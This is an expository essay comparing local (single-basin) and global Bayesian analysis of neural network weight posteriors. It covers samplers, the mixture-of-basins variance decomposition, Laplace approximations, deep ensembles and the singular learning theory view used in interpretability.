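# One basin or the whole posterior: local and global Bayesian analysis of neural networks

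## The posterior over a network's weights, and what restricting it to one basin does

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training changes. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the data well. A Bayesian neural network instead assigns a probability to every possible setting, based on how well that setting explains the data and how plausible it seemed beforehand. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. In a network of practical size, the posterior spreads over very many separate or loosely connected regions of good settings, and researchers disagree about how much of it to study.

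Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue for covering the whole posterior, because a network's predictions should take into account every solution that the data don't rule out. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, want to shift effort towards sampling accurately around a single solution. They doubt that current samplers can cover the whole distribution, and they want to use local sampling to work out how a particular trained network is built. Both approaches start from the same distribution, and a few lines of algebra show what a local study can recover from it.

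### From prior to posterior

The prior φ(w) is a probability distribution over the weights w before any data arrive, very often a broad Gaussian around zero. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels actually observed. For n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), it is convenient to work with the average negative log-likelihood,

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

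which is the familiar training loss (cross-entropy for classification, squared error up to constants for regression with Gaussian noise). Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood, so the posterior given the data D is

p(w | D) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)).

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature:

π(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβ Lₙ(w)).

Setting β = 1 gives back the ordinary posterior. Larger values sharpen it and smaller ones flatten it. Since n and β enter only as a product, flattening amounts to pretending that the data set is smaller. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, set β = 1/log n for theoretical reasons. With 50,000 examples that is about 0.09, so the sampler behaves as though it had some 4,600. (Conventions vary. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, use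 a temperature T and raise the prior to the power 1/T along with the likelihood.)

The Bayesian prediction for a new input's label is an average of the predictions of all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Everything below concerns how that average changes when it includes only part of weight space.

### Basins and modes

A mode is a point where the posterior density has a local peak. A basin is the region around a low-loss solution that no path leaves without an appreciable rise in loss. Papers often use "mode" for both, which causes no confusion when every basin has a single lowest point. The distinction matters in neural networks, where the floor of a basin can be flat over long distances or contain several shallow dips.

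Whether a rise in the loss is large enough to separate two dips into different basins depends on the temperature of the posterior. The density on a ridge ΔL above the basin floor is exp(−nβ ΔL) times the density at the floor. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and the ridge is 0.001 high, which is too small to notice on a training curve. At β = 1 the density on the ridge is lower by a factor of about 10²², so in practice a sampler won't cross it. At β = 1/log n the factor is about 100, and a sampler will cross now and then.

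Networks have many basins partly because reordering the hidden units, or flipping signs that cancel, gives new weights that compute the same function, and partly because a network can fit the same data with different functions. Yallup and colleagues show both effects in about the smallest network that can have them. It has two hidden units and nine parameters, and it learns a noisy version of the XOR problem (two inputs, with the answer depending on whether their signs agree). They used nested sampling, which is designed to measure the total probability mass under a surface with several peaks, and found 14 modes that each held at least a thousandth of the mass of the largest. With a prior that excluded the redundant copies, 2 modes remained, and they gave different boundaries between the classes.

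In larger networks, it is hard to define how many separate peaks the posterior has. Izmailov and colleagues took three samples from a single run of their sampler and plotted the posterior on the plane through them. Each sample appeared to sit on its own isolated peak, but a single run is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so the peaks are presumably connected outside the plane.

### Two samplers

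Nobody can write down the posterior of a real network in closed form, so researchers draw samples from it. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the cheap way. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, started from ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights downhill using a small random batch of m examples, and added Gaussian noise to every step:

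Δw = (ε/2) [∇log φ(w) + (n/m) Σ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + noise of variance ε,

with the sum running over the batch. Matching the noise to the step size ε keeps the weights from settling at the best point; they wander around it with roughly the spread of the posterior. An exact method would check each step against the full data set and sometimes reject it. Welling and Teh left the check out, on the ground that rejections become vanishingly rare as ε shrinks to zero. In practice people usually stop shrinking ε at some point, and then a bias remains.

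Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws from the true posterior if it runs for long enough, but it takes a lot of computation. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface whose height is minus the log of the posterior density. In each round, the algorithm gives the puck a random push, simulates its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation error. The end point can lie far from the start and still have a high chance of acceptance, so HMC explores much faster than a random walk. But each small step needs the gradient over the whole data set. Izmailov and colleagues needed 70,248 steps per sample for a modest image classifier, and spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU processors. A puck with limited energy also seldom clears a high ridge, and Neal recommends tempering methods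 when there are several isolated modes.

### The posterior as a mixture of basins

Cut weight space into regions B₁, B₂, and so on, one for each basin, and hand the sparsely populated ridges to whichever neighbour is closer. The unnormalised mass of region k is

Zₖ = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw, taken over Bₖ.

Call πₖ = Zₖ / Σⱼ Zⱼ the basin weight, the share of the whole posterior that lies in basin k (a number, unlike the density π(w) above). Let pₖ(w) be the posterior inside Bₖ, rescaled to integrate to one. Then

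p(w | D) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(w).

This identity assumes nothing about the shapes of the basins, and it holds for a tempered posterior if the exponent includes β. It also holds wherever the cuts are made, although a cut through the middle of a well-connected region produces "basins" from which a researcher learns very little.

The mass Zₖ depends on how well the basin fits the data and on its volume, so a wide basin with slightly worse loss can outweigh a narrow one that contains the single best setting. (The basin's free energy is −log Zₖ, so lower free energy means more mass.) The denominator of the weight πₖ includes the mass of every other basin, so someone who samples only inside basin k can in principle estimate Zₖ but not πₖ. Counting where training runs end up does not reliably give πₖ either, because a basin's pull on an optimiser or an HMC run need not be proportional to its mass, as Yallup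 and colleagues point out.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, constructed a case where the weights of such a mixture can be computed exactly. They restricted the inner weights of a two-layer network to a finite list of candidates and gave the last layer a Gaussian prior. For each candidate, fitting the last layer is then linear regression, which gives a Gaussian prediction in closed form. The full predictive distribution is a weighted sum of these Gaussians. Each Gaussian's mixture weight is proportional to the probability of the training labels under its candidate, averaged over the last-layer weights.

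With 200,000 random candidates and 10-dimensional inputs, up to 98% of the candidates kept a weight above one in a million. That threshold is low, since an even split would give each candidate five in a million. With 100 or 1,000 input dimensions, and about as many training examples as last-layer weights, a single candidate often had nearly all the weight. So even in this simple family, the mass may be spread widely or concentrated almost entirely on one candidate, depending on the sizes involved. The components here are frozen inner weights, not basins in the strict sense. Fisher and Marzouk also concede that a continuous prior might fill the gaps between the predictions and leave one broad hump. Even then, an approximation built on one good candidate would understate the uncertainty.

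### Two ways to restrict it

The cleaner way to localise a posterior around trained weights w∗ is to choose a region around w∗, set the density outside it to zero, and rescale the density inside. This doesn't change the relative probability of any two weight settings in the region. If the region is Bₖ, the result is pₖ.

Lau and colleagues begin with a hard boundary, a small ball around w∗, and then give it up because confining a sampler to a ball is awkward. They replace it with a Gaussian factor:

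p(w | w∗, β, γ) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w∗‖²).

The number γ is the localisation strength. In SGLD, it adds the term (ε/2) γ (w∗ − w) to each step, which pulls w back toward the trained weights w∗ like a spring.

Unlike the hard version, the Gaussian version replaces the original prior φ with the Gaussian. Strictly, it is therefore the posterior for a prior centred on the weights that training later found.

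The spring also changes the shape of the posterior within the basin. Along a direction where the loss curves upward with second derivative h, the samples have a spread of 1/√(nβh + γ), instead of the 1/√(nβh) they would have without the spring. If nβ = 4,600 and, for illustration, γ = 100, the spring narrows the spread by about 1% when h = 1 and cuts it to a fifth when h = 0.001. In a perfectly flat direction, the spring alone determines the spread. The distortion is therefore largest in the flat directions, which people studying local geometry most want to measure.

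The Gaussian never reaches zero, so it does not exclude other basins. Suppose another basin lies at distance 1 and has a loss lower by 0.02. The Gaussian lowers the log-density there by 50, but the better fit raises it by 92, so the formula gives that basin a higher density than w∗. In practice, runs stay near w∗ because they start there, the Gaussian pulls them back, they stop fairly soon, and they would have to climb a ridge to leave. Hitchcock and Hoogland, who use the same Gaussian, acknowledge that it takes their experiments outside the theory, which assumes a bounded region. They regard what determines the "effective support" of such a run as a central open problem.

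Some work examines only one mode of the posterior. In *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026) ran a single chain of an adaptive form of HMC on a 20-parameter classifier. They state that its 1,000 samples describe one local mode and should not be taken as the true posterior. They did this deliberately because the method they wanted to compare it with is also local.

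### What restriction keeps and what it loses

Let f(w) be any quantity computed from the weights, for instance the probability that the network gives to "yes" on a particular input. Write Eₖ[f] and Varₖ[f] for its mean and variance inside basin k. Averaging over the mixture gives

E[f] = Σₖ πₖ Eₖ[f].

For the variance, note that the average of f² inside basin k is Varₖ[f] + Eₖ[f]². Weight these by πₖ, add them up, subtract E[f]², and the total separates:

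Var[f] = Σₖ πₖ Varₖ[f] + Σₖ πₖ (Eₖ[f] − E[f])².

The first sum is the within-basin part, the average wobble of f around each solution. The second is the between-basin part, the disagreement among solutions. An analysis confined to basin 1 yields E₁[f] and Var₁[f]. It yields none of the weights, and nothing of the second sum. The error it makes in the mean is

E₁[f] − E[f] = (1 − π₁)(E₁[f] − E_rest[f]),

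where E_rest[f] is the average over all the other basins. This is small if basin 1 holds nearly all the mass, or if the other basins agree with it on average.

Suppose there are two basins, with posterior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. On some input, the networks in basin 1 predict "yes" with probability 0.9 on average, those in basin 2 with probability 0.2, and the standard deviation within each basin is 0.05. The global mean is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The within-basin variance is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the between-basin variance is 0.7 × 0.21² + 0.3 × 0.49² = 0.1029. The total variance is 0.1054, and about 98% of it comes from the difference between the basins.

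A researcher who samples only basin 1 reports 0.9 ± 0.05, while a colleague whose training run happened to land in basin 2 reports 0.2 ± 0.05. Each describes one basin correctly, but the narrow error bars don't indicate that another basin exists. The table adds two variations.

| Basin weights | Mean in each basin | Global mean | Within-basin variance | Between-basin variance | Result from basin 1 alone |
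|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.0025 | 0.1029 | 0.9 ± 0.05 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.207 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 | 0.9 ± 0.05 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.9 ± 0.05 |

In the middle row, basin 1 holds only 1% of the mass, but the local result is unchanged. In the bottom row, the two basins compute the same function, so the between-basin part is zero and the local answer is right however the mass is divided between them. The same holds for any number of such basins.

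That holds exactly only if the two basins have the same spread of functions around their centres, as they do when one is a relabelled copy of the other. It also depends on f. Copies agree when f is a prediction, but if f is the value of one particular weight, two copies that differ by a swap of hidden units can disagree completely, even though they compute the same function.

Izmailov and colleagues found something close to this. They compared the variance pooled over several HMC chains with the average variance inside one chain, using a standard ratio that is near 1 when pooling adds no variance. For the predicted probabilities, the ratio was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on the CIFAR-10 images and 98% on a set of film reviews. For the weights, some ratios were very large. The chains were therefore in different parts of weight space but mostly made the same predictions. This puts most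 test inputs near the bottom row of the table, though a minority may belong nearer the top. Comparing chains is not the same as comparing basins, because one chain may move through a large connected region with varied predictions, and a few chains cannot rule out a basin that none of them entered.

The balance between the two parts can also shift with the width of the network. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar split for images that show what the networks' internal features respond to. As the networks became wider, the variance between modes fell and the variance within modes rose.

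### Why a Gaussian is a poor picture of one basin

Even someone content with a single basin has to describe it somehow. A common shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which expands the loss around w∗ to second order,

Lₙ(w) ≈ Lₙ(w∗) + ½ (w − w∗)ᵀ H (w − w∗),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, so the basin becomes a Gaussian with covariance (nH)⁻¹, leaving the prior aside. Its mass is proportional to exp(−n Lₙ(w∗)) n^(−d/2) / √det H for a network with d weights. One trained network and its curvature are enough to compute all of this.

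The trouble starts when the minimum is degenerate, meaning that along some direction the loss stays flat or rises more slowly than a parabola. One weight is enough to show it. Compare a loss of w² with a loss of w⁴, for 10,000 examples and a flat prior:

- For w², the weights with loss below 0.0001 fill an interval of length 0.02. The posterior has a standard deviation of 0.007, and the Laplace approximation is exact.
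- For w⁴, the interval has length 0.2, and the true standard deviation is 0.058. The second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the Laplace formula divides by zero and returns an infinite variance and an infinite mass.

A prior of standard deviation 1 stops the formula from diverging, but the approximation then equals the prior, which is 17 times wider than the true posterior. A typical draw from it, at w = 1, has a loss of 1, and the true posterior density there is lower than at the centre by a factor of e^10,000. The mismatch grows with more data, because the true posterior keeps narrowing (as n^(−1/4)) while the approximation does not change.

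Neural networks produce such minima because they multiply weights from different layers together. The smallest example has one weight per layer, computes w₂w₁x, and should always output zero. Its loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is zero along both axes, so the best settings form a cross, which no ellipse resembles. H has determinant zero everywhere on the cross and is the zero matrix at its centre.

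Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how steeply the predictions change as the weights move, is positive definite everywhere. Neural networks typically fail both conditions. Singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning, covers such models, which are called singular. In a regular model with d weights, the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^(d/2), with the same exponent in every basin. In a singular model, the exponent can be smaller and can differ between solutions. Lau and colleagues named this exponent the local learning coefficient.

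Adding more Gaussians to the Laplace approximation can restore some of the between-basin part, but the within-basin part still depends on H and is still wrong wherever H is singular. *Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks* (Malmström, Skog and colleagues, 2023) extends the approximation in this way so that a prediction can have several peaks. This made the stated uncertainties markedly more reliable on two standard image sets and on camera-trap pictures of carnivores in Swedish forests.

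### Two different questions

Whether it matters what a one-basin analysis leaves out depends on what a researcher wants to know. For example, the full posterior's prediction for a new input is the sum Σₖ πₖ Eₖ[f], which weights each basin's average prediction by its posterior mass. One basin can approximate this sum only if it holds nearly all the mass or the other basins predict the same thing. Checking either condition requires information from outside the basin.

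The other question is how one particular network is built, such as which of its weights can move without harm or which of its parts work together. The answer depends only on the loss near w∗. If somebody discovers another basin with 99% of the posterior mass, π₁ falls to at most 0.01, but p₁ does not change. Using the global posterior would make the question harder to answer. Given a prior that treats the hidden units alike, it contains every reordering of them with equal weight, so every unit in a layer has the same average behaviour and "the seventh unit" no longer refers to anything. The basin weights matter again when the claim is about networks trained on this task in general, rather than this one network.

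## The case for the global posterior

Many researchers in Bayesian deep learning hold that a prediction should take into account every solution consistent with the data, and that analyzing only one basin therefore understates the prediction's uncertainty.

### Averaging over hypotheses

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, ask whether to fit a monthly record of airline passenger numbers with a straight line, a cubic, or a polynomial of degree 10,000. Most audiences pick one of the simple curves for fear of overfitting. Wilson and Izmailov pick the huge polynomial, because it includes the other two as special cases and some setting of its coefficients will describe the real process better than either. The flexible model risks overfitting if one has to choose a single setting, but one can use it safely by averaging over all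 settings, weighted by their posterior probability, as long as the prior favours sensible curves.

Wilson and Izmailov treat ordinary training as a crude version of averaging predictions over the posterior, with a single spike at the best weights in place of the full distribution. This approximation is adequate if the posterior is narrow and the predictions barely change across it. But the data usually leave a neural network's weights far from determined, and different settings explain the data equally well while making different predictions elsewhere. Choosing one setting ignores that disagreement, which Wilson and Izmailov regard as the basic reason networks are so often overconfident.

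Local approximations are still useful. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, holds that averaging distinguishes the Bayesian approach more than the prior or Bayes' rule does. By that standard, even a poor Gaussian around one solution improves on a single network. The objection is to sampling from only one basin. If two weight settings both fit well but compute nearly the same function, the second adds almost nothing to the average, so a researcher who can draw only a few samples should take the next one from another basin. Wilson and Izmailov concede that this requires training several networks, and that a one-basin method may be the better choice for a fixed amount of compute.

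They also don't assume that a basin must be small or uniform. Long valleys of low loss can connect separately trained networks and contain a variety of functions, and these valleys should dominate the average because they take up a lot of volume. A sampler that explored the whole of one valley might therefore capture much of the diversity they want. Their criticism applies most clearly to methods that describe a small patch around one set of weights.

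### Deep ensembles as approximate inference

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of one architecture, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Wilson and Izmailov regard it as an approximation to the posterior, although many papers class it as a non-Bayesian rival because it does not sample from one. Each member sits near a peak of the posterior (training with a penalty on large weights amounts to climbing one), so the ensemble approximates the posterior by a handful of spikes in different basins.

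*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) finds that the members of a deep ensemble reliably end up in different basins. It counts two networks as being in the same basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Networks that share the early part of training and then see the data in different orders meet this criterion, so networks must be trained separately from the start to reach different basins.

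Wilson and Izmailov compared the two approaches on a small regression problem whose data came in clusters with gaps between them. They combined 200 HMC chains to closely approximate the true Bayesian prediction. An ensemble of 50 networks came much closer to that prediction than variational inference, which fitted a simple distribution to the posterior within one basin. In the gaps, the ensemble was about as uncertain as it should have been, while the variational method was extremely overconfident. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly reduced its error, but drawing more samples from the variational approximation hardly changed its error.

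However, the variational method in this comparison also treated the weights as independent of each other, which misrepresents the shape of a basin. Some of its overconfidence may come from this assumption rather than from the restriction to one basin.

### How much the functions differ

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tried to explain why ensembles were outperforming Bayesian approximations in benchmarks. They suspected that the popular approximations explored one mode while ensembles trained from random starts reached several, and they compared the networks' predictions to measure the difference.

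On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained three convolutional networks with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They repeated parts of the study on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on the much larger ImageNet. Around each trained network they generated neighbours in four ways:

- stepping away from the weights in random directions
- switching off random units (dropout)
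- drawing from a Gaussian fitted to the last stretch of training, with each weight independent
- drawing from a similar Gaussian that keeps only the few directions in which the weights had varied most.

They then counted how often two networks chose different labels and divided by the error rate, so that a network would not count as diverse merely because it made more errors.

Networks trained from different starting points had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and predicted different labels for many inputs. The neighbours of a single trained network could lie far from it in weight space and still make similar predictions. Some neighbours were more diverse but less accurate, and independently trained networks combined diversity and accuracy better. Their advantage grew with harder data sets and stronger networks.

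On unfamiliar inputs, too, independently trained networks disagreed with one another more than the other sets did. Fort and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10, tested them on photographs of house numbers, and measured the disagreement among five sets of predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the predictions agree. The divergence was 0.384 for independent networks, 0.155 for random steps, 0.153 for snapshots from a single training run, 0.087 for the Gaussian with a few directions and 0.034 for the Gaussian with independent weights.

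These numbers describe four ways of moving around a solution that take little compute, and none of them draws from the localised posterior. For instance, a Gaussian fitted to the weights visited at the end of training is only as wide as the region the optimiser covers in that period, which can be much narrower than the basin. Fort and colleagues left posterior samplers out of the main study, but in an appendix they tried a variant of SGLD that periodically raises its step size to reach new modes. Three cycles of it found less diverse functions than three fresh starts. The experiments therefore show that restarting is an effective way to find different functions, but they don't measure how many different functions a basin contains.

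In this paper, "mode" means a distinct function rather than a peak in weight space. Fort and colleagues connected independently trained networks with curved paths. Along these paths, accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions changed. The networks were in separate basins by the straight-line test, but they might be in the same basin if curved paths count too.

### Adding local structure to an ensemble

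A spike doesn't capture the width of its basin, so an obvious improvement is to replace each spike with a local distribution. Wilson and Izmailov did this with MultiSWAG, which builds on SWAG. SWAG continues training a finished network at a constant learning rate, records the weights along the way, and fits a Gaussian to them. MultiSWAG repeats this for every member of an ensemble and averages predictions over draws from all the Gaussians.

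They tested MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity, drawing 20 samples from each Gaussian. On badly corrupted images, it assigned clearly higher probability to the correct labels than a plain ensemble with the same number of training runs. On milder corruption, its advantage was greatest when the ensemble was small. They also tried MultiSWA, which keeps only the centre of each Gaussian and so has no local spread. This beat the plain ensemble too, so part of MultiSWAG's gain came from moving each ensemble member to a better point. MultiSWAG still did better than MultiSWA on the most corrupted images.

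Fort and colleagues had also found that combining local sampling with random restarts worked better than using either alone. By 2020, it was therefore natural to expect an ensemble with local structure to outperform one without it.

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested the expectation on a larger scale and found that it fails for big ensembles. They used wide residual networks, in one or two sizes, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, they used a small language model trained from scratch. On QM9, they used a graph network to predict an energy of small molecules. They trained 30 networks for each pairing of data set and architecture, then repeatedly drew ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 from these.

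They added local structure after training, so that the plain and enriched ensembles were built on the same networks. They used three methods:

- SWAG, as in MultiSWAG.
- The last-layer Laplace approximation, which applies the Laplace method to the last layer only and freezes the others.
- The same approximation refined by a normalising flow, a learned invertible map that bends the Gaussian towards the true shape of the posterior.

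They judged the results mainly by the log score, the average logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the right answer on test data. A higher score is better. The table gives the log score and the calibration error (the typical gap between how confident the predictions are and how often they are right) on CIFAR-100. The row for averaged weights uses only the centre of each SWAG run, as MultiSWA does.

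| Method | Log score, 1 network | Log score, 20 networks | Calibration error, 1 network | Calibration error, 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | −1.022 | −0.755 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| Averaged weights | −1.002 | −0.754 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| SWAG | −0.960 | −0.772 | 0.020 | 0.079 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.997 | −0.779 | 0.025 | 0.082 |
| Laplace with flow | −0.995 | −0.805 | 0.013 | 0.103 |

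Every local method helps when there is one network, but with 20 networks, every method with local spread does worse than the plain ensemble. Averaged weights, which have no local spread, match the plain ensemble. Accuracy differs little between methods, at about 74% for one network and 79% for 20.

Jordahn and colleagues ranked the five methods by log score across all the data sets. With one network, SWAG had the best average rank, 1.4, and plain networks had the worst, 4.6. With 20 networks, the plain ensemble had the best, 2.2, and SWAG averaged 3.1. The plain ensemble didn't lead on every data set. On the film reviews, both last-layer methods tied with it at size 20, and on the molecules, SWAG and the flow were slightly ahead of it. Averaged weights did even better on the molecules, which again suggests that the gain came from the new centre and not from the spread around it.

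Ensembles with local structure kept a very small advantage in detecting unfamiliar inputs, even at sizes 10 and 20. Jordahn and colleagues mixed the test data with material from other sources, such as house numbers for the photograph classifiers and financial news for the review classifier, and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated the two. The advantage usually came with a worse log score on familiar data.

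### Why local structure stops helping

Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples made no difference. Neither did letting the members have unequal weights, because the weights that maximised the score on held-out data were almost exactly equal. But narrowing all the Gaussians by a common factor nearly always improved the score, so the local distributions were too wide for use in an ensemble.

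One reason they offer is that they tuned the width of each local distribution so that its own network would score well alone, and earlier work had found that an ensemble of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident. The confidence of an averaged prediction is at most the average confidence of the members, and it is lower whenever their top labels differ. If the members are well calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the members of the flow ensemble had an average accuracy of 73.5%, and the ensemble of 20 had an accuracy of 79.1%. With perfectly calibrated members, the ensemble's average confidence could not have exceeded 73.5%, so its calibration error would have been at least 0.056. Plain networks are overconfident to begin with, so averaging improves their calibration by lowering their confidence.

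The table fits this account. The method with the best-calibrated single networks has the worst-calibrated ensemble, and the other methods also rank in almost exactly the reverse order.

Jordahn and colleagues also suggest that the approximations may be a cause. SWAG and the Laplace method treat the distribution within a basin as Gaussian, and the last-layer methods ignore uncertainty in every earlier layer. They mention poorly chosen priors as another possible cause. The experiment is good evidence against adding these approximations to a large ensemble, but it doesn't show that the true distribution within each basin would make predictions worse, because none of the methods comes close to sampling it.

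For somebody who only wants good predictions, memory is usually better used for more networks than for local structure around each one. SWAG stores up to 100 past weight settings for each member, and the same memory would hold many more plain networks. Jordahn and colleagues recommend local structure mainly when memory allows only a few members, and then in the last-layer form, which takes less memory.

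### Equal weights are not posterior weights

A deep ensemble gives each member the same vote. Suppose that training lands in basin k with probability rₖ. As the ensemble grows, its prediction approaches

Σₖ rₖ f(wₖ),

where f(wₖ) is the prediction of the network found in basin k. The global posterior's prediction is Σₖ πₖ Eₖ[f]. The two agree in general only if training reaches each basin in proportion to its mass (rₖ = πₖ) and the trained network predicts what its basin predicts on average. In the earlier example of two basins with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the posterior's answer was 0.69. If training found each basin half the time, the ensemble's answer would tend to 0.55, and no number of extra members would fix it.

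Ensemble members are also unlikely to have even roughly equal posterior weights. A basin's mass contains the factor exp(−n Lₙ), so with 50,000 examples, a difference of 0.0001 in average training loss gives one basin about 150 times the mass of another with the same volume. Differences in volume could offset this gap or widen it, but nothing in the training procedure makes them offset it. Jordahn and colleagues found nearly equal weights, but they chose those weights for accuracy on held-out data, so their result is not evidence about posterior mass.

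Wilson and Izmailov have a partial answer. They argue that the aim is to compute the average prediction, and that the best points for doing so need not be samples from the posterior. This is true of numerical integration in general, which can evaluate a function at any convenient points, but such methods then weight each point to correct for where it was placed. Recovering the posterior average from trained networks would require weighting each one by πₖ/rₖ, and for a large network nobody knows either number. The success of deep ensembles is therefore stronger evidence for combining different solutions than for weighting them as the posterior does.

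### Assembling the posterior from local pieces

Where every basin is known and well behaved, the right weights can be calculated. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, put a Gaussian at each local minimum wₖ and give it a weight

cₖ ∝ φ(wₖ) exp(−n Lₙ(wₖ)) / √det Hₖ,

where Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives at the minimum, with the prior included. The right-hand side is the Laplace estimate of a basin's mass, up to a constant, so cₖ estimates the basin weight πₖ.

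One of their test problems can be worked by hand. An unknown number x has a standard Gaussian prior, and a precise measurement shows that x² + x is close to 2. The values x = 1 and x = −2 both fit perfectly, and the curvature is the same at each, so only the prior separates them. It favours 1 over −2 by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, which gives them weights of 0.82 and 0.18. The posterior mean is then about 0.45, whereas equal weights would give −0.5.

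The Gaussians are still approximations, so Egéa and colleagues correct for their shape by drawing from the mixture and weighting each draw by the ratio of the true posterior density to the mixture's density. They also study a version that accepts or rejects draws instead of weighting them. If the mixture fits well, the ratios are nearly equal and every draw counts almost fully. They prove that, under their assumptions, the fit improves as the data become more precise. With draws from the prior, the weights instead become more uneven, until a single draw carries nearly all the weight.

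They applied this to a network with one input, two hidden units, one output and seven parameters. The data were noisy outputs of a known network at 100 inputs. The posterior had two modes when they fixed five parameters at their true values and inferred the other two, and eight modes when they inferred all seven. In both cases the usable share of 1,000 draws approached 100% as the noise shrank.

The eight modes are redundant copies of one solution. Swapping the two hidden units, or flipping the signs of the weights around either one, leaves the network's predictions unchanged, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equivalent settings. The prior is the same for all eight, so each has exactly one eighth of the posterior weight. The example demonstrates sampling from a posterior with several peaks, but any one of the eight would have given the same predictions as all of them together.

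Two of the method's assumptions make it hard to apply to large networks. It assumes a complete list of the modes, and Egéa and colleagues leave the effect of missing some as an open problem. It also assumes that every minimum curves upwards in all directions, which excludes degenerate minima. The masses of degenerate minima can shrink with n at different rates, but the formula for cₖ relies on a common rate that cancels when the weights are normalised.

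### A dissent about local samplers

Some researchers who also want good predictions doubt that a sampler has to explore widely. In *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied the distributions that samplers produce in practice, using far larger computing budgets than earlier work. They note that sampling has given promising results, better than those of other approximations, and argue that its localised behaviour is not inherently a disadvantage. They also report that samplers handle a network's symmetries differently from other approximations.

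A local sampler loses nothing when the basins it misses are copies of the one it explores, as in the seven-parameter network. It also loses little if it covers a large connected region with varied functions, like the valleys that Wilson and Izmailov describe. The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues found considerable agreement among the predictions of separate chains, as one would expect in these cases. Fort and colleagues' results show a larger loss, but for cruder local methods. Whether a sampler is handicapped by being local thus depends on how much of the variety in functions it can reach, which can't be determined by counting the basins it missed.

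### What the scores measure

Nearly all the evidence in this literature comes from scoring predictions on accuracy, log score, calibration, and the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. These are the right measures for someone who relies on the output, such as a doctor who needs to know when a classifier's prediction is uncertain. But they are computed from outputs alone, so two networks that give the same outputs get the same scores, no matter how much their internals differ.

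Wilson and Izmailov regard a second weight setting that computes the same function as wasted effort, but it could be useful to someone studying how networks work if the two settings reach the same answers by different internal routes. Similarly, Jordahn and colleagues found that local spread adds nothing to a large ensemble's score, but that spread could still be very informative about which weights in a network matter and which can move freely. They did not look for this, and an ensemble's average would hide it because the average does not show how any single member behaves.

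## The case for the localised posterior

Interpretability researchers study how a trained network works inside. Many of those who use singular learning theory (SLT) sample around one set of weights at a time because they are studying the particular network that training produced. They treat a network in another basin as a different network, even if it performs just as well.

### What the loss around a network reflects

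This approach assumes that the shape of the loss around a network's weights reflects how the network computes. Hitchcock and Hoogland list cases where the link is easy to see. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. If a unit's input is never positive on the data, the unit always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights don't affect the loss. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one can rise while the other falls by the same amount. Both cases give the loss a flat direction, which corresponds to a fact about this particular network, either that a unit is idle or that two units do the same job.

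Other flat directions exist everywhere in weight space. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it never changes the function, so this flatness comes only from the architecture.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) cautiously states the general idea that the geometry of the loss often reflects a model's internal structure and its training data. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) goes further and proposes "structural Bayesianism", the view that posterior mass depends on the algorithm inside a model as well as on the model's predictions, so the posterior can favour one algorithm over another that predicts equally well. The paper mainly studies Turing machines and offers the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis.

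The ReLU examples start with a known network structure and derive the geometry from it. An interpretability researcher has to infer the structure from the geometry, which is harder because an idle unit and a duplicated unit both produce flat directions.

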